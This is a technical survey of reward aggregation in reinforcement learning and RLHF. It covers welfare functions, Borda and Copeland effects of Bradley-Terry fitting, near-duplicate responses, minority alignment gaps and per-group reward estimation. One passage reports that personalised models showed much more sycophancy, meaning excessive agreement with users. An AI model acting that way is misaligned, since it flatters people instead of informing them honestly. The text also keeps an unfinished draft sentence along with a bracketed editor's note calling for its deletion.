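# Aggregating many people's reward functions into one trained policy

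## What is being aggregated, and into what?

Reward aggregation is the problem of choosing one way for an AI system to behave when its users want different things from it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to score well on a numerical measure. A *reward function* represents a person's wishes by assigning a number to each action in each situation, high where the person likes the action and low where they don't. Training then produces a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Users may all have different reward functions, but a developer who trains one system for all of them gets one policy, so the developer needs a rule for deriving it from the many reward functions. Candidates include maximising the sum, product or minimum of people's rewards, voting over policies, and following pairwise majorities.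 Most of these come from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

### One environment, many reward functions

The usual formal setting is a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and, in the textbook version, one reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) keeps the states, actions and transitions common to everybody and gives each person *i* a separate reward function, $R_i$. For example, if a program decides where a town's only ambulance waits between calls, residents of the north and the south can agree completely about the roads, the traffic and the likely emergencies but disagree about how good it is to have the ambulance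 parked in the north.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of action *a* in state *s*. Person *i*'s *expected return* from it is the average reward that person gets per step over the long run:

$$J_i(\pi)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_i(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

A common variant discounts rewards that arrive later. Under both definitions, the return is the sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, weighted by how often the policy visits that pair. These frequencies are the policy's occupancy measure, and the set of all possible occupancy measures is the occupancy polytope, over which people can vote. Because the return is linear in the occupancy measure, mixing two policies mixes everyone's returns in the same proportions. If one policy gives two people returns of 1 and 0 and another gives them 0 and 1, some policy gives each of them 0.5.

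### A language model as the one-step case

A chatbot doesn't need most of this machinery. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the episode ends after that response. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a Markov decision process with a horizon of one step and no transitions, so a party's return is its expected reward over prompts and the model's responses to them. In that paper, a "party" can be an individual or a stakeholder group, as long as its preferences persist from prompt to prompt. The language model is already a policy before fine-tuning. It assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these along a response gives the probability of the whole response (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*).

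A developer has no ready-made reward function. People find it hard to score text consistently, but they can say which of two responses they prefer, and *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts from those choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the version that OpenAI researchers used for InstructGPT, which has three steps.

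1. Labelers write demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this. The result serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Labelers rank several responses to the same prompt, between four and nine in InstructGPT's case, and the researchers train a *reward model* $r(x,y)$ to predict the choices. They assume the *Bradley-Terry model*: a labeler prefers response $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean a coin flip. A gap of 2 means the labeler picks the better response about 88% of the time.
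3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to score well on the reward model without straying too far from the reference policy.

The objective in the third step, leaving aside an extra term that InstructGPT used to preserve its pretraining, is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

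The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the responses varied and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model has seen data and its scores are meaningful. In their style experiments, labelers judged only style, and the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

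If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would have a simple formula, which *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta=0.1$. Small errors in the reward can therefore cause very large differences in behaviour when $\beta$ is small. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) stresses this danger, but its $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here, so there the problem arises when $\beta$ is large. Nobody can list every possible response, so training only approximates the formula, by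 sampling responses and adjusting the policy to make high-scoring ones more likely.

A single reward model $r$ is fitted to all the labelers' comparisons, even though labelers often disagree. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement is surely noise. Ziegler and colleagues shared an understanding of their task, yet they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts. But some of the disagreement comes from labelers who want different things, and fitting one reward model resolves those conflicts by a rule that nobody chose.

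### Judging one policy by many returns

Suppose for now that everyone's reward function is known. Each policy then yields a list of returns, one per person. A *welfare function* turns that list into a single number, and we choose the policy with the highest number. The sum, the product and the minimum are all examples of welfare functions.

Pareto optimality is a weaker test that needs no welfare function. A policy is *Pareto optimal* when no other policy is better for someone and worse for no one, and the return lists of all such policies make up the *Pareto front*. The test is hard to object to. If everyone has the same favourite policy, a rule that always chooses a Pareto optimal policy must choose that one or another that everyone likes equally well. But the test does little to narrow the choice, since even a policy that gives one person everything and the rest nothing can be Pareto optimal.

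Choosing among the points on the front usually means comparing people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of *level* (is Ann under this policy at least as well off as Bob under that one?) from comparisons of *units* (does Ann gain twice as much from the switch as Bob loses?). Maximising the minimum requires comparing levels, and maximising the sum requires comparing units. If neither comparison is meaningful and there is no common zero point, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. With three or more options, no rule can rank them consistently for every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options when ranking a pair, and avoid making one person a dictator. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring each person's strength of preference doesn't help unless their scales have something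 in common.

The data do not put people's rewards on a common scale. Alamdari and colleagues note that a person's behaviour can reveal a reward function only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. If all of Ann's rewards are doubled, her favourite policy stays the same, but the policy that maximises the group's sum may shift in her favour. Comparisons of responses do not determine the constant either, because a constant added to every reward cancels out of every Bradley-Terry probability. Yet Zhong and colleagues observe that a different constant can lead to a different welfare-maximising policy. InstructGPT's developers chose their constant by convention, shifting the reward so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. That was harmless with one reward function, but with several, each needs its own zero, and the choice of zeros can affect which policy is selected.

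The Bradley-Terry model expresses rewards in a fixed unit, the log-odds of a choice. But log-odds measure how consistently people choose, not how much they care. The model can therefore assign larger reward differences to a careful labeler with mild preferences than to a hasty one with strong preferences.

One way to make people's returns comparable is to rescale them so that each person's worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. This only stipulates that the numbers are comparable, and philosophers have long objected to it. On such a scale, a person who is content with cheap food and a person whom only caviar satisfies both score 1 when they get what they want, and it is not obvious that fairness should count these as equal. Economists have argued over such comparisons since at least the 1930s. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a reply to Roy Harrod first published in 1938,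 Robbins (1997) thought that his differences with Harrod had very slender practical implications. They matter a great deal for training a policy, because they determine whether adding up rewards makes sense. It is also disputed whether social choice needs these comparisons. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) concludes that the claim that it does is false on a narrow reading, but that the current state of the field supports it on a broader one.

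### Why not give everyone their own policy?

If people want different things, the obvious answer is to personalise models instead of aggregating preferences, as Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average will be direct, and the 40% will needlessly get a worse product. Personalising would help them without making the product worse for the majority. It is also affordable now, because one graphics processor can serve thousands of small per-user adapters on top of a shared model.

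For tone, length and level of detail this seems right to me-too easy to dispute only at the edges, where personalisation has costs of its own. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization*

[Drafting slip: the unfinished paragraph just above, beginning "For tone, length and level of detail", should be deleted. The section continues here.]

The argument is strong for tone, length and level of detail, but personalisation also has drawbacks. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 13 models with and without user profiles and stored memories. With them, the models did worse on average on measures of irrelevant personal references (by 45.9%), narrowed information (by 41.7%) and sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user (by 61.7%). The gains can also be uneven. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*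 (2026), models adapted more readily to users with prosocial values than to those who prize self-enhancement, and the researchers warn that a profile good enough to tailor advice can also be used to tailor persuasion.

The bigger limit is that many responses affect people other than the user. Gârbacea accepts this, and would keep the standards for factual accuracy, safety-critical information and harm to third parties the same for everyone. But people disagree about what those standards should be, so setting them still requires an aggregation rule. OpenAI's researchers raised the same difficulty in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they noted that separate models for separate groups might still affect the wider society.

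Shared resources give another reason. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent serving a whole group with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value, while a team of agents that could message each other achieved 30%. In a clinic-booking setting, however, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Both arrangements used the same trained model, so the experiment is much stronger evidence about who should make a shared decision than about whose rewards should shape the training.

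### Ten people and three responses

A small example lets us compare aggregation rules numerically. Ten people share a model that receives one prompt and can give one of three responses. A might be blunt, C heavily qualified, and B in between.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of seven people | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Each of three people | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The example already uses the stretched scale, because each person's favourite scores 1 and their least favourite scores 0. A person's score of 0.6 for B means they are indifferent between getting B for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of their favourite and a 40% chance of their least favourite. It is an extra assumption that 0.6 means as much to one of the seven as to one of the three.

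A policy is a set of probabilities $(p_A, p_B, p_C)$ that add up to 1. Each of the seven gets a return of $p_A+0.6\,p_B$, and each of the three gets $0.6\,p_B+p_C$. Since there are only two distinct returns, every policy can be plotted in two dimensions, with the return of the seven on the horizontal axis and that of the three on the vertical. Always answering A is at (1, 0), always answering B is at (0.6, 0.6), and always answering C is at (0, 1). Mixtures of these policies fill the triangle between the three points.

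The long side of the triangle, from A to C, contains the policies that never answer B. Its midpoint, a coin flip between A and C, gives everyone 0.5, while B gives everyone 0.6. If a policy sometimes answers A and sometimes answers C, shifting small, equal amounts of probability from each to B makes all ten people better off. So a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it never answers A or never answers C, and the Pareto front consists of the two short sides, from A to B and from B to C. If B were worth less than 0.5 to everyone, it would lie below the long side, and the front would be the straight line from A to C.

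The example has no KL penalty. With one, the optimal policy would keep some probability on every response the reference policy gives, and its returns would fall slightly inside the front. The numbers of people, seven and three, do not affect the shape of the triangle. They matter only when the aggregation rule depends on how many people are in each group. Moving from A to B lowers the return for each of the seven by 0.4 and raises it for each of the three by 0.6. Moving from B to C lowers the return for each of the seven by another 0.6 and raises it for each of the three by only 0.4.

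## What does training on pooled preferences do with disagreement?

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one shared reward function. When people actually want different things, a model fitted to their pooled preferences resolves the conflicts by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method.

### The fitted rewards follow the Borda count

Let $P(y\succ z)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response $y$ to response $z$, and suppose the developer draws responses for comparison from a distribution $D$. The *Borda score* of a response, after Jean-Charles de Borda, is its average win rate against a random rival:

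$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

If the reward model is free to give each response any number, and comparisons are unlimited, the fitted rewards rank the responses exactly by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the key identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and their proof takes a few lines. The fit minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

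If we change $r(y)$ and hold the other rewards fixed, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)}=D(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-P(y\succ z)\big]$$

At the minimum the slope is zero for every response, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathrm{Borda}(y)$$

The left side is the win rate the fitted model predicts for $y$. It is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

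In the ten-person example, suppose everyone always picks the response they like better and all pairs come up equally often. A response compared with itself counts as half a win.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.37 | −0.58 |

The order is A, then B, then C. The fitted rewards predict that A beats B 64% of the time and C 76% of the time, but the true figure is 70% for both. The fit matches each response's average win rate but gets the individual pairs wrong.

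Borda ranks A above B, the compromise, because A beats both of its rivals by seven to three. This happens despite Borda's reputation for favouring compromises, which critics complain rewards blandness. The fit would be identical if everyone valued B at 0.9 instead of 0.6, because they would make the same choices, even though B would then give the ten people a total of 9 and A only 7.

Noisy choices do carry some information about strength of preference, but not enough. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that no algorithm can reliably recover a population's average rewards from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Imagine a population in which everyone mildly prefers *b* to *a* and picks it two-thirds of the time. In another population, half the people pick *a* about two-thirds of the time and the other half pick *b* practically always. Response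 *b* wins two-thirds of the comparisons in both. But the average advantage of *b* in the second population can be as large as we like, because someone who already picks *b* 99.9% of the time can't reveal much more enthusiasm. (The worst-case loss of total welfare, or distortion, does have a finite bound if everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1.)

Developers often take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fit then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so the order stays the same. The majority vote discards the margin, so a 51–49 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. With such one-sided labels, the best-fitting rewards can also grow without limit unless the developer adds a penalty on large rewards.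 Procaccia and colleagues show that a penalised fit still ranks responses by their average win rates.

### Near-duplicate responses change the result

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with. An election usually has a short, fixed list of candidates, but a developer samples responses from a language model, which may produce one answer in twenty phrasings and another in two.

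Procaccia and colleagues give an example with three responses and three types of people. 40% of the population rank the responses *a*, *b*, *c*; 30% rank them *c*, *a*, *b*; and 30% rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Each person picks the higher-ranked of two adjacent responses ten times out of eleven. Adding up the win rates gives *a* 1.59, *b* 1.50 and *c* 1.41, so *a* gets the highest reward. Adding an exact copy of *c* changes the totals to 2.04 for *a*, 2.14 for *b* and 1.91 for each copy of *c*, so *b* now gets the highest reward even though nobody's preferences have changed. This happens because *b* beats *c* 64% of the time and *a* beats it only 45% of the time, so each extra copy of *c* helps *b* more than *a*. Majority labels don't solve the problem, because under the Copeland rule the three responses start with one win each and the copy gives *b* a second win.

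Adding a copy of an option can change the trained policy even when it doesn't change how the options rank. In the ten-person example, a second copy of C leaves A ahead of B but narrows the gap in their fitted rewards from 0.58 to 0.44. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy makes A about 80 times as likely as B, compared with about 320 times without the copy.

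Procaccia and colleagues propose a repair that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. They represent each response as a point in an embedding space, where similar texts lie close together, and set its weight to the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other sampled response. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. If the space is a square with responses at three corners, for example, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A near-copy placed beside one of the responses weighted 0.375 mostly splits that response's weight with it, while the other weights fall only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. They prove that the weighted fit is stable when someone adds a near-duplicate, provided that people's rewards change smoothly across the space.

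Much depends on that proviso. Inserting "not" into a sentence may barely change its embedding but reverse what people think of it. The developer also has to choose the embedding, the distance measure and the boundaries of the space, so some of the arbitrariness moves from the sample to these choices.

Procaccia and colleagues tried both fits on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicate descriptions changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard fit, but left the average scores for the three topics about the same under the weighted fit. The researchers built the dataset to show the effect and don't claim to know how often it occurs in practice.

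### A reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes that each response can have any reward, independently of the others. Under that assumption, if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. A real reward model has to score responses that weren't in its training data, so it computes rewards from features of the text, and changing one reward changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the response everyone prefers can then fail to get the higher reward.

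Suppose the responses in the ten-person example have two features, bluntness and clarity. A scores 1 on bluntness and 0 on clarity, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores −1 and 0. The original rewards are then exactly 0.5 + 0.5 × bluntness + 0.1 × clarity for each of the seven people, and 0.5 − 0.5 × bluntness + 0.1 × clarity for each of the other three. The two groups disagree about bluntness, but all ten people like clarity.

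We now add B′, an edit of B that is very slightly less blunt (−0.01) and a little clearer (1.06). It is worth 0.601 to each of the seven and 0.611 to each of the three, so all ten people prefer it to B. But a linear Bradley-Terry reward fitted to all six pairs has weights of about 0.65 for bluntness and 0.03 for clarity. It scores B at 0.035 and B′ at 0.030, so training would push the policy towards B.

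The comparisons with A and C cause the trouble. A beats B by seven to three, which counts against clarity, but B beats C by the same margin, which counts in its favour, so the two nearly cancel. Only the choice between B and B′ shows that people value clarity, and those responses are so similar that getting the pair wrong barely worsens the fit. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to spending a limited budget. Disagreement limits how large the weights can grow, and most of that budget goes to the directions in feature space with the most comparisons, or to the longest ones.

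The theorem of Ge and colleagues covers Bradley-Terry and a broad family of other convex losses. Models fitted with these losses also fail *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the model to reproduce the ranking formed by the pairwise majorities whenever that ranking is consistent and the model can express it. Penalising the model only for disagreeing with majorities restores this property. It can't restore unanimity, because a linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority treats a unanimous pair the same as one decided by a narrow majority.

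Ge and colleagues do offer a rule with both properties. It considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. A computer can do this efficiently by solving a series of small linear programs. But the rule determines only a ranking, and KL-penalised training also depends on the sizes of the reward differences, which would have to come from somewhere else.

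A more flexible reward model may not fix the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that it can persist for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded weights, even with only three voters and two features. For each size of model, they show that there is some dataset it fails on, but the datasets in their proofs need more responses as the model grows. A large model may well handle any particular dataset correctly. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and transformers.

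Their positive result is that a linear fit respects every unanimous preference, including those between responses it has never seen, if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and all span the same distance. Uniform directions are not enough if the distances vary. No real dataset is perfectly uniform, but the result suggests practical steps, such as rescaling the differences between responses and collecting more comparisons in neglected directions. In the example, that would mean collecting more pairs that differ mainly in clarity.

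Thousands of labelers will rarely be unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore think the property matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because one response can easily be better than another on all of them.

### Small groups lose their influence

Even when the fitted rewards rank the ten people's responses sensibly, the resulting policy can almost never give the answer the three prefer. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta=0.1$, the fitted rewards in the table produce a policy that answers A 99.7% of the time, although the seven who prefer A cast only 70% of the votes.

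Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, try to put a lower limit on such losses. They define a group's *alignment gap* by scoring policies with the group's own reward, less the KL penalty. The gap is the score of the group's ideal policy minus the score of the policy trained on pooled feedback. For linear rewards, their argument gives

$$\text{Gap}(u)\;\geq\;\frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L D^2}\;\varepsilon^2\,(1-\eta_u)^2$$

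- $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the feedback. A smaller share makes the bound larger.
- $\varepsilon$ measures how unusual the group's choices are. It is the distance between its choice probabilities and those of some other group $j$, minus the largest distance between $j$ and any group except $u$. With only two groups, it is just the distance between them.
- $D$ is an upper limit on the length of a response's feature vector.
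- $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the feature vectors. It is zero, and the bound trivial, if the responses leave some direction of feature space uncovered.
- $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. A weaker penalty makes the bound larger.
- $L$ is one divided by the lowest probability that the policy gives to any response.

The published theorem has $\varepsilon$ and $1-\eta_u$ without the squares. The proof squares an earlier bound on the error in the reward parameters, so it supports only the weaker version above. The proof also assumes that one reward function can reproduce the pooled choice probabilities exactly, which is false in the ten-person example.

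The bound is of little practical use for a language model, because some responses are extremely unlikely, which makes $L$ enormous and the right-hand side almost zero. The gap is also between the pooled policy and one made for a single group. If two groups have different ideal policies, any shared policy, including the max-min policy that Chakraborty and colleagues recommend, leaves at least one of them with a gap. So the theorem doesn't show that pooling is worse than other ways of choosing one policy.

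Their experiment on reward models is more informative. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators, one preferring responses that an elementary school student could understand and the other preferring responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. They trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups' preferences and tested how often it predicted each group's choices.

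| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

At 10:1, the model is less accurate for the minority than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Most of this loss of accuracy already occurs at 2:1. A developer could easily miss it because overall accuracy on test data with the same 10:1 mixture would be about 0.69, no lower than with balanced groups. However, these were simulated groups with opposite instructions, and real groups probably share more of their preferences.

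A policy trained on pooled preferences can fail to reflect what the minority prefers. In a small GPT-2 experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, 80% of the simulated feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Pooled training made the reviews positive but left them long.

Balancing the groups may not always be enough. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) fitted one simple reward model to three simulated groups of 20 raters each. One group wanted concise answers, one detailed and one technical. The model predicted 56.2% of one group's choices, but only 41.2% and 40.3% of the other two groups'. The evidence is thin, with 971 comparisons in all, but it suggests that a reward model can fit some groups worse than others even when the groups are the same size.

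## Can each group's rewards be learned from its comparisons?

A developer can estimate a reward function for each group and combine them with a welfare objective, rather than let pooled comparisons settle conflicts between people. Maximising the product or the minimum of people's returns requires separate estimates, while maximising the sum requires at least an estimate of their average. A developer can learn these estimates from comparisons only if enough of the comparisons come from the same person or the same known group.

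### One comparison per person is not enough

Procaccia and colleagues proved that pooled win rates don't determine even the sum of people's rewards. Suppose ten people compare A and B, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. In one population, seven people prefer A by a reward difference of 1 and three prefer B by 3. In another, all ten prefer A by 0.104. A wins about 52.6% of comparisons in both populations, but B has the higher total reward in the first and A has the higher total in the second.

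| | A's win rate | A's lead in total reward | Share choosing A twice if asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 52.6% | −2 | 37% |
| United | 52.6% | +1.04 | 28% |

A wins equally often in both populations, but B is better in total for the divided one. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example. The problem arises because the logistic curve flattens out. Halpern and colleagues point out that win rates reliably reveal average rewards only if the probability of a choice rises linearly with the reward difference.

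Egalitarian objectives are even harder. Zhong and colleagues imagine that half the population values A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Every response wins half its comparisons with every other, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Only B gives both halves something, but the pooled data don't distinguish it from A or C. According to Halpern and colleagues, Chidambaram and colleagues proved that a developer who collects only one comparison per person cannot determine which of two responses is better under an egalitarian objective, however many people take part, and Ge and co-authors proved the same for people who choose without noise. Both results hold even when each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features.

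A second answer from the same person helps because it shows which preferences go together. The last column of the table gives one example, assuming that people answer independently each time. To see why different questions help, suppose rewards depend on two features and people choose without noise. Each person's weights then point in some direction on a circle, and each answer shows which half of the circle contains that direction. With one answer per person, two equal groups pointing north and south look the same as two pointing east and west. Two answers place a person in the wedge where two halves overlap, and well-chosen questions can make the wedge very narrow.

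Chidambaram et al. and Ge et al. both found that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, under mild structural conditions. Noise-free choices still don't show how much anyone cares, so the scale of each person's rewards has to come from another source. Cherapanamjeri et al. reached a similar conclusion for people who pick the best of three responses, under structural conditions. In the example with two halves, such people would pick A half the time, C half the time and B never, while indifferent people would pick each a third of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that rankings of three or more responses are necessary, but that is too strong if the same person can compare two pairs.

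Existing data often barely meet the requirement. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a platform that collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. A user may want brevity for one task and detail for another, so those few votes may reflect different preferences. Some votes may not express a preference at all. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that a forced choice can make indifference look like disagreement, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes answer without having a preference.

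### Estimating known groups together

If the developer knows which party made each comparison, the simplest approach is to fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each party's data. Zhong and colleagues improve on this by assuming the parties care about the same few things to different degrees. Each response has *d* known features, and every party's reward depends on the same *r* combinations of them, where *r* is much smaller than *d*. Their method has three steps.

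1. Fit the shared combinations and each party's weights on them, using everybody's comparisons at once.
2. Draw a confidence set around each party's estimated reward function. The set is narrow for features that the party's comparisons cover well and wide for the others.
3. Score every candidate policy by its welfare under the least favourable reward functions in those sets, and choose the policy with the highest score.

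The third step is called *pessimistic* optimisation. It stops the developer from choosing a policy merely because the data contain too little information about its faults. But under a max-min objective, a party with poor data can have a low pessimistic return, so the policy may end up serving the party with the least informative data instead of the one that is worst off.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor, the welfare lost by using estimates instead of the true rewards is at most

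$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

Here *n* is the smallest number of comparisons from any party, and *M* is the number of parties. $C^*$ is large when some party's comparisons poorly cover the best policy's responses. The same bound holds for the sum, the geometric mean and the minimum, so the choice among them doesn't have to depend on which is easiest to estimate.

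Fitting each party separately would replace the bracketed expression with roughly *d*, so sharing helps when there are many more than $r^2$ parties. With five shared combinations, that means many more than 25, so the theory is of little use to a developer with two or three large groups. Adding parties also doesn't remove the need for data from each one. Zhong and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss below about $C^*\sqrt{r/n}$, however many parties there are.

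The guarantees also require the parties to differ enough to reveal all *r* combinations. They compare the chosen policy only with other deterministic policies, which would exclude any mixture of A and B in the ten-person example.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, three states and nine actions, which was small enough to check all 729 deterministic policies. Their method lost less Nash welfare than separate or pooled fits at every sample size, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. The separate fits improved with more data, but the pooled fits still lost a lot of welfare, even when every party counted equally. These results support keeping the party labels, but they provide little evidence about language models, for which the worst-case optimisation in the third step would require a lot of computation.

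### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

Often the developer knows who made each comparison but not which people want similar things. Chakraborty and colleagues find groups with an *expectation-maximisation* algorithm. The developer picks the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each person to the model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices taken together. It then refits each model to the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

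This works only if each person makes several choices. Suppose that in each choice, a person's own group would pick a particular option with probability 0.7 and another group would pick it with probability 0.3. After ten choices, the person will typically have picked their own group's more likely option seven times, which makes the right group about 30 times as likely as the other. After a single choice, the algorithm can only group people by that one answer, so it puts a person in the wrong group 30% of the time.

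Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on 60 simulated users, 30 from each of two groups with contrasting instructions. On each of three datasets, it assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. But the researchers had set the number of groups to two in advance, and the groups were easy to tell apart.

The results were weaker in a harder test, in which Aouad and colleagues drew 4,000 simulated users, with five comparisons each, from 200 varied personas. They used the algorithm to estimate the population's average reward. Splitting users into two groups gave a better estimate than fitting one reward function to all the data, but using three or five groups was worse than using two. Aouad and colleagues suggest that splitting the data left too little for each group, or that the algorithm had settled on a poor solution. Real populations may not fall into a few neat groups.

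### Sharing data with small groups

Even with perfect labels, a separate reward model for a small group has little data. Its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the model for a group that supplies 1% of the data has about ten times the error it would have with as much data as the whole population provides. This is a particular problem for max-min training, which uses the estimates to find the worst-off group.

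*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) adds to the reward model a layer that all groups train together. The layer's outputs represent shared traits, such as being concise or correct, and each group has its own weights on them. This is similar to the approach of Zhong and colleagues, except that each group's weights must be non-negative and add up to one.

According to the theory, every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows, regardless of how much the group contributes. That can't be right, because a group that made no comparisons would still get an accurate reward function. The mistake in the proof is treating all the groups' errors as one common error. The model can learn what the traits are from pooled data, but it can learn how much a group values them only from that group's own comparisons. The advantage of sharing traits is that each group needs only enough data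 to learn a few weights, which is less than it would need for a whole reward function.

The experiments are a better guide. In one, a GPT-2 model wrote film reviews for a majority who wanted them short and a minority who mainly wanted them positive but also liked them short. In the other, a small Qwen model solved school maths problems for a majority who mainly wanted brevity and a minority who mainly wanted step-by-step explanations. Both groups in the maths experiment also gave some weight to correct answers. The table shows the minority's average score after max-min training.

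| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, separate rewards | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

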